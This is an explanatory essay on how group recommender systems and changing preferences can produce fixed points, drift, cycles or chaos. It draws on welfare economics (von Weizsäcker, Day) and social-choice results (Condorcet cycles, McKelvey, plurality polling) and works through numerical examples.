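# Cycles, drift and stability in group recommender systems that change the preferences they learn from

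## What is a group recommender loop, and what counts as instability?

A group recommender turns the preferences of several people into one shared suggestion or ranking. For example, when a household picks a film for the evening, the system knows or guesses each member's tastes, and everybody watches the same film. MusicFX, from 1998, chose radio stations for whoever was exercising in a fitness centre, and O'Connor, Cosley and colleagues (2001), in *PolyLens*, described a film recommender for groups. Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), who trace this history in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, find few such systems in real use and say the big platforms, including Spotify, do not yet make them widely visible. This probably understates how much they are used. Spotify reports 100 million listening hours a month for Jam, a shared session with group recommendations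 (though members also queue songs by hand). Instagram's Blend merges the recommendations of friends in a chat into one feed of short videos, according to Engadget's *Instagram now lets you combine your Reels recommendations with friends*.

The same description covers much larger groups. A forum's front page or a news site's most-read list shows thousands of people the same ranking, based on what those people liked or clicked. Few of them think of themselves as members of a group making a decision, but the page is formally a group recommender, like the household's film recommender.

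Two more terms are needed before anything can move. A preference profile is the list of every member's preferences at a given moment, in the simplest case a table of ratings. An aggregation rule is the method that turns the profile into a group choice. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, use six common ones:

- Additive utilitarian: add up the members' ratings of each item and recommend the item with the highest total.
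- Least misery: score each item by the lowest rating anyone gives it, and recommend the item with the highest score.
- Most pleasure: recommend the item with the highest single rating.
- Majority: score each item by the rating that most members gave it, so that ratings of 5, 2 and 2 make a score of 2, and recommend the item with the highest score.
- Approval: count the members who rate an item above a fixed threshold. The scheduling tool Doodle, which *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) gives as a very basic group recommender, works much like this.
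- Taking turns: members choose one after another. (The literature usually calls this rule "fairness".)

These rules can give different answers from the same ratings. In *Group modeling*, Masthoff (2004) gives an example in which three viewers rate ten television items from 1 (really hate) to 10 (really like). Three of the ten items are enough to show two rules producing different results.

| | Item A | Item B | Item G |
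|---|---|---|---|
| John | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Adam | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Mary | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 17 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The additive rule recommends A, with 21 points. Least misery recommends G, because nobody rates it below 5. The two rules rank the three items in opposite orders. A's total doesn't show how much Adam loathes it. But G is an item that nobody hates and nobody really likes. *Algorithms for Group Recommendation* (Felfernig, Atas and colleagues, 2018) identifies the risk of choosing such an item as a weakness of least misery.

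How often the two rules disagree depends on the menu. On Masthoff's full list of ten, one item ties for the highest total and has the highest minimum, so both rules can recommend it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) argues that when the rules disagree, the ratings alone do not determine the group's choice, and someone must also choose the rule.

Group size matters too. PolyLens used least misery on the assumption that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. In a community of ten thousand, the same rule would let one hostile rating keep almost any item from being recommended. Adding up ratings has the opposite fault, because one person's rating barely counts in a large group and a member with unusual tastes may be outvoted every time.

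### The loop in two steps

Now let the household use the recommender every evening, and let what it watches affect what it wants next. Write U(t) for the preference profile in round t and y(t) for the output in that round. Then

y(t) = F(U(t))

U(t+1) = G(U(t), y(t))

F is the recommender, which includes the aggregation rule and anything else between the ratings and the screen. G describes how this evening's film changes people's ratings by tomorrow. A viewer may grow fond of what the system keeps showing, or tired of it. Other people also influence a viewer. Jannach and colleagues mention members who adapt their choices to the group's expectations, and the influence of an item's displayed average rating on individual decisions.

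This is a simplified version of how control theorists write the problem. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats the AI system and each user as linked dynamical systems, each with an internal state that the other's output updates. It requires the system's output to make a real difference to the user's state. If G ignores y(t), there is no loop worth studying. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses nearly the same equations for large platforms, where engagement shapes the ranking, which then shapes what people see and come to prefer. A forum's front page has the same loop as the household, with more rows in the table.

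Definitions of a closed loop differ on what has to change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) defines the loop as a system that suggests items and then adapts to the choices people make, which could happen without anyone's tastes changing. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the loop is closed only if the recommended content changes users' preferences over time. The two-step form can cover both definitions if U includes both users' preferences and the recorded data that stand in for them.

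The equations simplify by leaving out chance events and assuming that the group keeps the same members. Fixed membership is a reasonable assumption for a household, but in a gym the profile changes whenever someone walks in, even if nobody's taste has changed. The recommender in these equations also has no memory, so anything it carries over from one round to the next, such as whose turn it is, has to count as part of the state.

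With F and G fixed, today's state determines tomorrow's, and the loop can behave in a handful of ways.

A fixed point is a state that the loop reproduces exactly. For example, a household watches a thriller, likes thrillers just as much afterwards, and so watches another one the next day.

Drift is sustained movement of preferences or outputs in one direction, including narrowing towards a few items. For example, a group's preferences drift towards thrillers if each thriller raises everyone's rating of thrillers a little and lowers their rating of everything else.

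A cycle is a sequence of states that repeats after a fixed number of rounds. For example, a household wants a comedy after watching a thriller, then wants a thriller again after watching the comedy.

Chaos is movement under fixed rules that never settles or repeats and depends sensitively on the starting point. Suppose a household has an appetite u for thrillers between 0 and 1, the recommender fills a share y = u of the evening with them, and the next evening's appetite is 4u(1 − y). If one household starts at 0.200 and its neighbour at 0.201, nine evenings later their appetites are 0.96 and 0.45. (This is a textbook formula, useful for its behaviour. Nobody has found that viewers obey it.)

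These categories are not entirely separate. On a bounded scale, drift cannot continue forever because ratings stop when they reach 1 or 10, and the drift may end in a fixed point. Strict chaos needs a continuous scale. If three viewers give three items whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, there are a billion possible profiles, so a loop without chance or hidden memory must eventually return to an earlier profile and repeat from there. A cycle that takes millions of evenings to repeat would still look like chaos to the viewers.

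### Four meanings of "stable"

People who call a group recommender stable may mean that the rule F stays the same, that the outputs settle, that the preferences settle, or that the result is good for the members. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the three viewers in the table show why it is a mistake to treat them as the same.

Suppose first that nobody's ratings ever change and the household uses the additive rule. It watches A every evening, even though Adam rates A 1 out of 10. So the rule, the output and the preferences can all stay constant while the result is bad for a member. Under least misery, the household would instead watch G every evening, and nobody would be miserable or especially pleased.

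Now suppose the viewers get bored. Watching an item lowers everyone's rating of it by 2 points for the next evening (never below 1), and the rating recovers fully after one evening without the item. The additive rule stays the same.

| Evening | Total for A | Total for B | Total for G | The household watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 18 | 17 | A |
| 2 | 17 | 18 | 17 | B |
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 17 | A |
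| 4 | 17 | 18 | 17 | B |

The profile on evening 4 is the same as on evening 2, so the household alternates between A and B from then on. The outputs never settle, even though the rule is fixed. Inspecting only the code would not reveal this instability, because it comes from F and G together.

Adam is better off in this cycle than he was at the fixed point, since every second evening he gets an item he rates 9. But the total over two evenings is lower than when nobody got bored and A ran every night (39 points against 42), so John and Mary might disagree that the cycle is an improvement. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish fairness at each recommendation from fairness over a longer period, and the alternation does badly by the first measure but rather better by the second. Instability, in the sense of outputs or preferences that keep changing, is therefore not a fault in itself.

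Outputs can also stay the same while preferences change. If Mary's rating of A slid from 10 to 8 and nothing else changed, A's total would fall from 21 to 19 and A would still win, so the group would see the same item every evening while Mary lost interest in it. The reverse happens by design in MusicFX, where the music varies even if nobody's ratings do. As Masthoff describes it, the system drops stations that someone strongly dislikes, ranks the rest by average rating, and picks at random from the top few, favoring the more popular ones. The random draw keeps it from playing the same station all day and from neglecting minority tastes. For a rule like that, "the outputs settle" has to mean that the probabilities settle.

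A recommender's policy, the rule that determines its output in each situation, can be optimal for its stated objective without making the loop settle. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) examines this possibility in detail.

"Good for the members" is the hardest to define, because the loop changes the preferences used to judge it. Say that Adam, after a month of A, comes to rate it 8. The household has found something everyone enjoys if we judge by the ratings at the end of the month, but if we judge by the ratings at the start, it made Adam watch what he hated until he stopped minding. Neither the additive rule nor any other rule that uses only current ratings can distinguish these two accounts. Someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count, or how to weigh them.

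### Circular optimisation

Each switch between A and B raises the household's total under the ratings in force at the time. On evening 2, switching from A to B raises it from 17 to 18. On evening 3, switching back raises it from 12 to 21. These gains add up to 10 points, yet the household is now watching A again with the same ratings as before, and it can make the same gains again two evenings later. Under the original ratings, A beats B by 21 to 18, so the household had nothing to gain from leaving A.

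We can call this circular optimisation, though the term is not standard in economics, voting theory or machine learning. It means a series of changes that returns to its starting point even though each change is an improvement by the preferences held at the time. A household that takes turns choosing by a fixed rota also repeats itself, but this doesn't count because each choice isn't supposed to improve on the last. Circular optimisation can happen even when tastes don't change. Under pairwise majority voting, a group can go round in a circle while every member's preferences stay the same, which is known as a Condorcet cycle.

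## Can a series of improvements lead back to its starting point?

A series of improvements can lead back to its starting point, even for one person whose choices are consistent at every moment. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets of goods, where what the person wants next depends on the basket they have just consumed.

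| After consuming | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

Someone who has A swaps it for B, then swaps B for C, then swaps C for A. Every swap is an improvement by the tastes held at that moment, and after three of them the person has A again, along with the tastes that go with A. (If the three rankings belonged to three voters, they would produce a Condorcet cycle.)

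In von Weizsäcker's terms, an improvement sequence is a series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the one before, judging by the preferences that the earlier basket induced. A basket induces the preferences that a person settles into after consuming it for long enough. In his simplest model this takes one period, so today's preferences depend only on yesterday's basket.

His interest in circles comes from a problem in welfare economics. Economists usually judge a change by whether it gives people more of what they prefer. If the change also alters what they prefer, the standard depends on the change being judged. Someone used to A may prefer B, but once used to B may prefer A, so their preferences don't settle which is better.

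Von Weizsäcker proposes comparing two baskets, A and B, by checking whether a series of small improvements leads from one to the other. If such a series leads from A to B but none leads from B back to A, then B is better in a definite sense, and nobody has to decide whether the old tastes or the new ones are right. This only works if no series of improvements returns to its starting point, because every basket in such a cycle would be "better" than every other.

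### When improvements cannot circle

Preferences are adaptive, in von Weizsäcker's sense, if a person who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y to x once used to y. For example, someone with adaptive preferences who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences satisfy the definition trivially.

This definition excludes going back and forth between two baskets, but it allows a circle of three, like the one in the table above. The person prefers B to A both while used to A and once used to B, and the other two swaps work the same way.

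So von Weizsäcker adds three assumptions:

- Continuity: if a person strictly prefers y to x, a small enough change in the baskets or the tastes does not overturn this.
- Non-satiation: the person always prefers a basket with more of every good.
- Regularity: draw the curve of all baskets that a person likes exactly as much as x, and draw it again for different tastes. The two curves either coincide or meet only at x. With more than two goods, he also assumes that if an improvement sequence leads from x through y to z, some mixture of x and z could replace y as the intermediate step.

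Theorem 1 is that under these assumptions, adaptive preferences make every improvement sequence non-circular. The general proof is long, but there is a short one for the case where satisfaction has a numerical score that we can compare across tastes. Write ρ(x) for the tastes that basket x induces, and U(x; q) for the satisfaction from x under tastes q. Suppose that people enjoy any given basket most once they are used to it. Then an improvement sequence from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ gives

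U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ U(x₂; ρ(x₂))

Each "<" marks a swap the person wanted, and each "≤" marks the person getting used to the new basket. The score rises with every swap and never falls, so the sequence can't return to x₀. No such score exists for the three baskets in the table, because A would have to score higher than itself.

The full proof does not use the score. For two goods, it relies on the shapes of the curves. For more goods, von Weizsäcker takes the intermediate basket farthest from the plane containing the origin and the first and last baskets, and replaces it with a mixture of its two neighbours. Repeating this step brings the whole sequence into the plane, where the two-good proof applies.

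Theorem 2 goes in the opposite direction and needs a further condition, that a person with a constant budget and constant prices always ends up with the same basket, whatever tastes they started with. Given this condition, continuity, non-satiation and non-circular improvement sequences, there is a continuous function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. Von Weizsäcker calls V a quasi-utility function. It resembles the utility function of someone with fixed tastes, but it ranks baskets by what the person can reach through improvements. He also shows that preferences must be adaptive in this case.

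Suppose that at certain prices the person eventually settles on y, their long-run choice, though they could have afforded x. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) constructs an improvement sequence from x to y. The person starts at x and shops at those prices with slightly too little money for y. If the shortfall is small enough, their first purchase improves on x. Once their tastes have settled close to those that go with y, they receive the missing money, so the last step is an improvement too. If long-run choices formed a cycle, joining such sequences would produce a circular improvement sequence, which the assumptions exclude. Long-run choices therefore never cycle, so a standard theorem by Samuelson and Houthakker gives a utility function for them.

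The 2005 paper defined "adaptive" to mean that improvement paths do not circle. Theorem 1 is an important addition because it derives this property from an assumption about how people get used to things.

Habits alone do not guarantee that V exists. Von Weizsäcker conjectured in 1971 that a long-run utility function exists, but *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (Pollak, 1976) gives a counterexample. In the class of linear habits that Pollak studied, such a function exists only when the short-run demands come from an additive utility function, which sums a separate satisfaction from each good.

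A two-good example shows what happens when the conditions do hold. Let z be the ratio of thrillers to comedies that someone consumes, w the ratio they are used to, and p the price of a thriller relative to a comedy. Von Weizsäcker uses the demand function

z = b · w^μ · p^(−1/γ)

where μ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of habit. Take b = 1, μ = ½ and γ = 2, start with equal amounts at equal prices, and let w catch up with z once per round (in his version it catches up continuously). Now double the price of thrillers. The ratio drops from 1 to 0.71 immediately. The person then gets used to fewer thrillers, and it falls to 0.59, 0.55 and 0.52 on its way to 0.5. Habit amplifies the original change, but each further step is smaller than the last because μ is below 1. This is drift that ends in a fixed point.

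That fixed point need not be the best one available. If the final basket depends on the tastes a person started with, they can get stuck at a worse one. Von Weizsäcker gives the example of health care. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own system. He supposes that V gives each system a different rank, so two of the countries could improve but probably won't. He also describes a supplier whose advertising shifts a customer's starting tastes just far enough that the customer settles at the worse of two points, and suggests that such advertising might be illegitimate. A recommender's first few suggestions could have the same effect.

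### When heavy consumption reverses taste

By contrast, *Rational choice and erratic behaviour* (Benhabib and Day, 1981) shows that when preferences depend on experience, a person's choices can cycle or move erratically even if the person makes the best choice in every period and prices and income stay constant. *Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* (Day, 1985) gives a version of this result short enough to derive here.

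A consumer divides an income m between goods x and y, which both cost 1. Their satisfaction is x^a · y^(1−a), and with this formula the best plan is to spend the share a of the income on x. So a measures how strong the taste for x is. It depends on what the person consumed in the period before:

a(t+1) = α · x(t) · y(t)

The product x·y is largest when the person spends half their income on each good. Consuming more x strengthens the taste for x until spending on x reaches half of income, and weakens it beyond that point. Day calls this preference reversal.

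Now let z be the share of income spent on x, so that x = mz and y = m(1 − z). The consumer spends the share a, which means z(t+1) = a(t+1), and substituting gives

z(t+1) = α · m z(t) · m(1 − z(t)) = r z(t)(1 − z(t)), with r = αm²

The appetite for thrillers in the previous section followed this formula with r = 4. Other values of r produce different behavior. All three consumers below start by spending a fifth of their income on x.

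| Round | r = 2.8 | r = 3.2 | r = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Later | settles near 0.64 | alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 | stays erratic |

The formula has a fixed point at z = 1 − 1/r, and near that point each round multiplies any deviation from it by 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the multiplier is −0.8, so the share overshoots by less each round and settles. At r = 3.2 the multiplier is −1.2, so the share moves away from the fixed point until it alternates between two values. Day reports that when r is above about 3.57, the outcome depends on the starting point and can be a cycle of any length or a path that never repeats.

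Because r contains the square of income, an 18 per cent rise in income moves a consumer from r = 2.8 to r = 3.9. In the model, income therefore determines whether people's tastes settle. Day concludes that the poor behave repetitively, the middle class vary their consumption predictably, and the rich are unpredictable. Ysander objects in *Comment on Day* that such conclusions assume a psychological constant that doesn't change with income, an assumption he finds far-fetched. The objection seems right. The model is good evidence that a simple rule can generate all these patterns, but it is poor evidence about which people will show each pattern.

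At r = 3.2 the consumer is engaged in circular optimisation. After spending 0.51 on x they prefer to spend 0.80, and after spending 0.80 they prefer 0.51. This breaks von Weizsäcker's definition, so Theorem 1 does not apply to this consumer, and the model doesn't contradict it.

The consumer at r = 2.8 also breaks the definition, though this is less obvious because their spending settles. When used to a share of 0.69, they prefer 0.60, and once used to 0.60, they prefer 0.69 to it. They pass through values like these on the way to 0.64 if they can choose freely. But if a seller offered only those two baskets, in turn, the consumer would accept every offer and cycle forever. A recommender that decides which options people see is in the seller's position, so it may still be able to lead people in circles even if they settle down when choosing for themselves.

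### Attachment or reversal?

The two sides disagree about how consumption changes taste. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people become attached to what they have, while Benhabib and Day allow for people turning against what they consume heavily.

Von Weizsäcker's evidence for attachment includes statistical studies in which past consumption of a good raises present demand for it, experiments in which people value a coffee mug more highly once they own it, and the tendency to stay with the default option. Prussian kings also had to push their subjects into eating potatoes, and afterwards the subjects preferred them. This is a lot of evidence for habit, though some of it has other explanations. People also buy the same product again because switching is costly or because they haven't tried the alternatives. Von Weizsäcker counts these cases as adaptive preferences too, because the theory doesn't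 need to explain why people choose as they do, but this makes the hypothesis easier to confirm. None of this evidence tests the regularity assumption, which Theorem 1 also needs.

His second argument is that people with the opposite kind of taste would lose money. Suppose someone sells their piano for €500, then misses it so much that they pay €700 for a similar one. They wanted both trades, but they end up with a similar piano and €200 less. Others could make a living from such people, so he expects learning and natural selection to remove such tastes. The argument is persuasive for pianos but much weaker for films, because someone who tires of thrillers and returns to them a day later loses nothing that a trader could gain.

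In *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, the published version of his paper, Day credits Peter Hammond's work from 1976, including *Endogenous Tastes and Stable Long-Run Choice*, with the most general treatment of when changing tastes settle. As Day summarises this literature, stability is closely tied to acyclic choice, meaning that at constant prices and income, a consumer who has rejected something does not choose it later. Day rejects acyclic preferences "out of hand". His main evidence is that people seek variety, and hardly anyone chooses food acyclically. But he concedes that the statistical work of the time could not test the question. Ysander adds that the examples show that cycles are possible, but not that they are probable, and that search and uncertainty about quality could explain the same behaviour. He suggests that the real puzzle may be why total demand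 looks so stable.

Von Weizsäcker answers the argument from variety by using longer periods. A person who alternates between meat and fish has unstable tastes from day to day, but over a month they eat a steady mixture of both and may well be attached to that mixture. On this view, the household in the previous section that alternated between items A and B consumes a constant basket of one A and one B every two evenings.

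Whether this removes the problem depends on what the period is for. It may be the right way to judge the household's welfare. It doesn't help a recommender that recalculates every evening, because the tastes it responds to are the daily ones, and its outputs keep alternating however long a period an economist chooses. The likeliest reading of the evidence is that both sides are right on different time scales, with attachment over months and years and reversal over hours and days. (Recommender models treat the short-run effect as satiation.)

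People may still alternate between two options even if they foresee how each choice will change their tastes. Day describes a rich consumer who enjoys skiing more after a beach holiday and the beach more after a skiing holiday. Even if this consumer plans the whole future with these changes in mind, the best plan is to alternate.

Tastes that would settle by themselves can also become unstable when something else adjusts at the same time. Day imagines two groups who trade two goods, with each group gradually coming to want only the good that the other group owns. A dealer raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Day derives conditions under which the price settles if tastes are fixed, and tastes settle if the price is fixed, yet the two together do not settle. Call the strength of the dealer's response K. (It grows with the speed of the price changes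 and depends on how much of each good there is.) Near equilibrium, the price settles if

K · (1 − a₁)² / a₂ < 2

where a₁ and a₂ are the two groups' tastes for the first good, which group 1 owns. With K = 3 and both tastes at one half, the left side is 1.5 and the price settles. Once the tastes have moved to 0 and 1, the left side is 3, and the price no longer settles. This doesn't contradict von Weizsäcker either, because a price change can make someone worse off and his theorem is only about improvements. But a recommender that adjusts to people while they adjust to it also has two moving parts, and testing each part separately would miss this kind of instability.

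### Does a route of improvements lead to something better?

Even if improvement sequences never circle, V measures welfare only if the end of such a sequence is really better than its beginning. To support this, von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer an improvement sequence to staying where they are, even though they know that their tastes will change along the way. He calls this the Improvement Axiom and considers it a weak assumption.

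Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, accepts that adaptive preferences capture something important about people but doubts the axiom. The axiom is plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano. But someone taking up smoking or drinking might refuse the whole sequence if they saw it in advance, even though each cigarette or glass may be an improvement by their current tastes. Vanberg also points out that the axiom introduces preferences over whole sequences, while the rest of the theory is about preferences over single baskets.

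Vanberg's other objection is that V could be used to justify coercion. Suppose a person at x would refuse to move straight to z, but would accept y and then, from y, accept z. V ranks z above x, so an adviser who treats V as the person's true interest could recommend imposing z at once, as when a parent forces a child to play the piano. Von Weizsäcker says he wants to respect people's choices because they are people's own. Vanberg replies that this requires no single correct ranking, whether or not preferences are adaptive.

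A rival approach assumes that people have preferences about which preferences to have. Hayashi (2025) builds a formal model with layers of such preferences and applies it to investment in taste and in patience. Von Weizsäcker objects that this kind of theory usually still assumes fixed preferences, only at a higher level.

Adam, the viewer who hated item A, came to rate it 8 after a month of watching it. On von Weizsäcker's approach, we would ask whether he could have reached that rating by steps he wanted at the time. Being made to watch A was not such a step, so that month alone gives no reason to call the result an improvement. On the other approach, we would ask whether he wanted to become someone who likes A.

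### Tastes that depend on other people

The theorems concern one person, whose tastes depend only on their own past. Von Weizsäcker expects similar results when people imitate each other. If a good becomes more attractive once the neighbours have it, a price cut has a larger effect in the long run than in the short run, as with habit. He cautions that the welfare analysis is harder, because the strength of the influence changes, for example with information technology.

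Influence can also produce oscillations that die out. *Optimal growth when tastes are inherited* (de la Croix and Michel, 1999) studies an economy in which each generation inherits its aspirations for a standard of living from the one before. The best growth path may overshoot and swing back before it settles, even when the planner gives future generations full weight.

Von Weizsäcker's 2005 paper sketches how to extend his theorem to groups by combining all the members into one "super-person". A change counts as an improvement only if every member gains. He also assumes that nobody minds if a neighbour gains much more, which he calls a "no envy assumption".

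The household's alternation between A and B doesn't meet this standard. When the additive rule switches from A to B on the second evening, Adam goes from an item he rates 1 to one he rates 9, but John drops from 8 to 4 and Mary from 8 to 5. When the rule switches back, Adam drops from 7 to 1. Each switch raises the total but makes somebody worse off, so the theorem would not rule out this cycle even if the extension were fully worked out.

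Von Weizsäcker also notes in the same paper that he can't simply extend his theorem to goods that come in whole numbers. This makes the theorem harder to apply to film recommendations, because a household watches one film or another, not fractions of several. A system that recommends a mixture of films over time, or picks at random with adjustable probabilities, comes closer to the continuous choices that the theorem needs.

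Fashion is the clearest case of influence that can cycle. Ysander describes consumers who buy status goods to keep or improve their place in the social order. This defeats itself if enough people do it. The trend-setters move on first, and after a while the others follow. Nobody fully anticipates the cycle, because it depends on what other people do. The followers are the kind of imitators von Weizsäcker has in mind. With imitators alone, tastes might well settle, so a cycle also requires some people who drop a thing because others have taken it up.

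## Can a group go round in circles when no member does?

A Condorcet cycle, the circle that majority voting can produce even when nobody's preferences change, needs only three members and three items.

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose a recommender replaces the current item whenever a majority prefers another one. If the group has A, members 2 and 3 prefer C, so the recommender moves to C. Members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so it moves to B. Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so it returns to A. The cycle takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. (Pairwise judgements pooled from many people, including those used to train language models, can contain the same circle.)

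Over a full round, each member gains one place twice and loses two places once. Member 1, for example, drops from best to worst when C replaces A, then climbs back one place at a time. Every step harms somebody, so no step counts as an improvement in von Weizsäcker's extension to groups, which requires every member to gain.

Trying the items in a different order would not help. Whichever item the recommender stops at, two of the three members prefer the same other item, so any rule that settles on one item has to overrule a majority.

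### Why totals cannot go round

The additive rule does settle if ratings are fixed. It cannot follow the same circle because A's total would have to exceed itself. Von Weizsäcker's three baskets had no consistent score for the same reason. The argument also applies to least misery and any other rule that gives each item a single score based only on fixed ratings.

Here are some ratings that fit the three rankings.

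| Member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 17 |

The additive rule recommends A and stays there, although members 2 and 3 both prefer C. If each member gave 3, 2 and 1 points to their best, middle and worst items, every item would total 6, so A wins only because of how strongly the members say they feel. Majority voting doesn't need this information. The additive rule also assumes that a 9 from member 1 means the same as a 9 from member 3. Member 3 could change the result to C, their favourite, by rating A at 4 instead of 6.

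The group goes round in circles again if its members get bored as they did in the household that alternated between two items, but take one evening longer to recover. Everyone's rating of an item is then 2 points below its usual level the evening after they watch it, and 1 point below the evening after that.

| Evening | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | The group watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
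| 1 | 18 | 16 | 17 | A |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 17 | C |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 11 | B |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 14 | A |
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 17 | C |
| 6 | 15 | 16 | 11 | B |
| 7 | 18 | 10 | 14 | A |

The group now goes from A to C to B and back to A, as it did under majority voting. The argument against circles fails because the totals change between comparisons. B beats C by 16 to 11 on the third evening, but C would win by 17 to 16 if the group weren't tired of either.

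The list of items watched doesn't show whether a circle comes from majority voting or from boredom, and the two need different remedies. Adding up ratings stops the circle that comes from voting, but a group whose circle comes from boredom is already adding them up. Asking the members to rate all three items again each evening would show which circle they are in.

### When items differ in more than one way

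Some kinds of preferences rule out majority cycles. Suppose three people are choosing how loud to play music, and each has an ideal volume and likes a setting less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. If the ideals are 3, 5 and 8, then 5 beats every other volume, because two members prefer it to anything quieter and two prefer it to anything louder. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) gives the general result, which goes back to Duncan Black, that majority preferences never form a cycle when members have preferences of this kind on a single dimension.

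Adding a second dimension usually destroys this order. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that each voter has an ideal point in a space of two or more dimensions and always prefers the closer of two options. Unless some point is unbeaten, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Unbeaten points are rare because, with an odd number of voters whose ideal points all differ, a point can be unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters' ideal points form pairs on opposite sides of it, each pair on a straight line through it.

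For example, suppose three people share a music station with one dial for tempo and one for loudness. Their ideal settings form an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from the centre. If a proposal lies just short of the current setting's mirror image in the line through two of the ideals, it is slightly closer to both of them than the current setting is, so it wins by two votes to one. Starting from the centre, five such votes can take the setting to just under 2.0, 3.5, 5.3, 6.9 and then 8.7 units away. A majority approved every step, yet everyone has gone from 2 units from their ideal to about 7 or more. A sixth vote can bring the setting straight back to the centre, with everyone in favour.

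McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that the result doesn't depend on measuring preferences by distance. Votes can lead almost anywhere, including to points that are worse for everyone than some alternative, as long as preferences are continuous and no two people have the same preferences over even a small region of options.

Whoever chooses the proposals therefore seems to have great power. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) point out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that, to have this power, the person must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose anything, and the voters must vote honestly and respond to tiny differences. A committee chair rarely has all of these conditions, but a recommender that has learned its members' tastes and picks the next option for comparison comes closer to having them.

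Even then, moving far from the centre may take many votes. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideals on either side of it. If the smallest circle that touches every median line has radius r, a winning proposal can be at most 2r further from the circle's centre than the proposal it replaces, and a proposal more than 2r closer always wins. In the triangle, r is 1. In a group whose tastes are more evenly balanced, r is smaller and moving outwards takes more steps, which tend to jump back and forth across the space. Miller therefore thinks that "anything can happen" overstates McKelvey's theorem.

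A group can also rule out circles by ignoring small improvements. In *Dynamical Convergence in the Euclidean Spatial Model* (Tovey, 1992), voters accept a proposal only if it is closer to their ideal by more than some fixed margin. If the margin exceeds 2r, no sequence of votes can return to an earlier point, and voting stops after a limited number of steps. Requiring each proposal to be very different from the current one doesn't prevent circles. Tovey constructs a cycle of votes around a triangle like the one above, with steps as large as we like. So a recommender using this remedy should set a threshold for how much better the next item must be, rather than how different.

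McKelvey's theorem is about what a sequence of votes can reach, but where the sequence tends to go depends on what the proposer wants. *A dynamical model of political equilibrium* (Kramer, 1977) studied two parties that want votes. As *Repeated Downsian Electoral Competition* (Duggan and Fey, 2006) describes the model, the governing party keeps its old platform, and only the party out of power can choose a new one, looking no further than the next election. It picks the platform that wins the most votes against the incumbent. Kramer showed that the winning platforms converge towards the minmax set, which consists of the platforms that lose by the least against their strongest challenger.

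In the music example, this set is the triangle and everything inside it. A setting inside can lose by two votes to one at worst, but a setting outside can lose by three to nil. From a distant setting, a proposer who wants votes will therefore tend to move inwards, while one with a particular destination in mind could move outwards.

Tovey identifies two weaknesses in Kramer's result. The steps may be so small that the platforms hardly move, and a sequence that reaches the set may leave it again. For instance, the centre of the triangle loses two to one to a setting just outside an edge. So vote-seeking tends to confine a group to a central region, but the group may keep moving within that region.

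### Fixed preferences, changing votes

So far the members have always voted for what they prefer. People who can see a poll may vote differently, for example by abandoning a favourite that has no chance of winning. Their votes can then cycle while their preferences stay the same.

*Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies this under plurality voting, in which everyone votes for one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Everyone starts by voting for their favourite. A poll publishes the counts, all voters respond at the same time, and the next poll publishes the new counts.

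One vote rarely changes the winner, so most voters would have no reason to choose one ballot over another if they treated the poll as certain. The model therefore assumes that each voter allows for a tiny chance that any other voter will switch. Voters compare ballots in the most likely cases where their vote would matter, usually those that need the fewest switches.

If the runner-up is at least four votes ahead of every lower candidate, a single update settles the vote. Each voter leaves their own ballot out of the count, so they see a lead of at least three. It would then take fewer switches to make the race between the two leaders close than to bring anyone else into contention, so everyone votes for whichever leader they prefer. The leaders' original supporters don't switch, all the other candidates drop to zero, and nobody wants to change their vote again. This holds for any number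 of candidates. With three candidates, a lead of two votes is enough.

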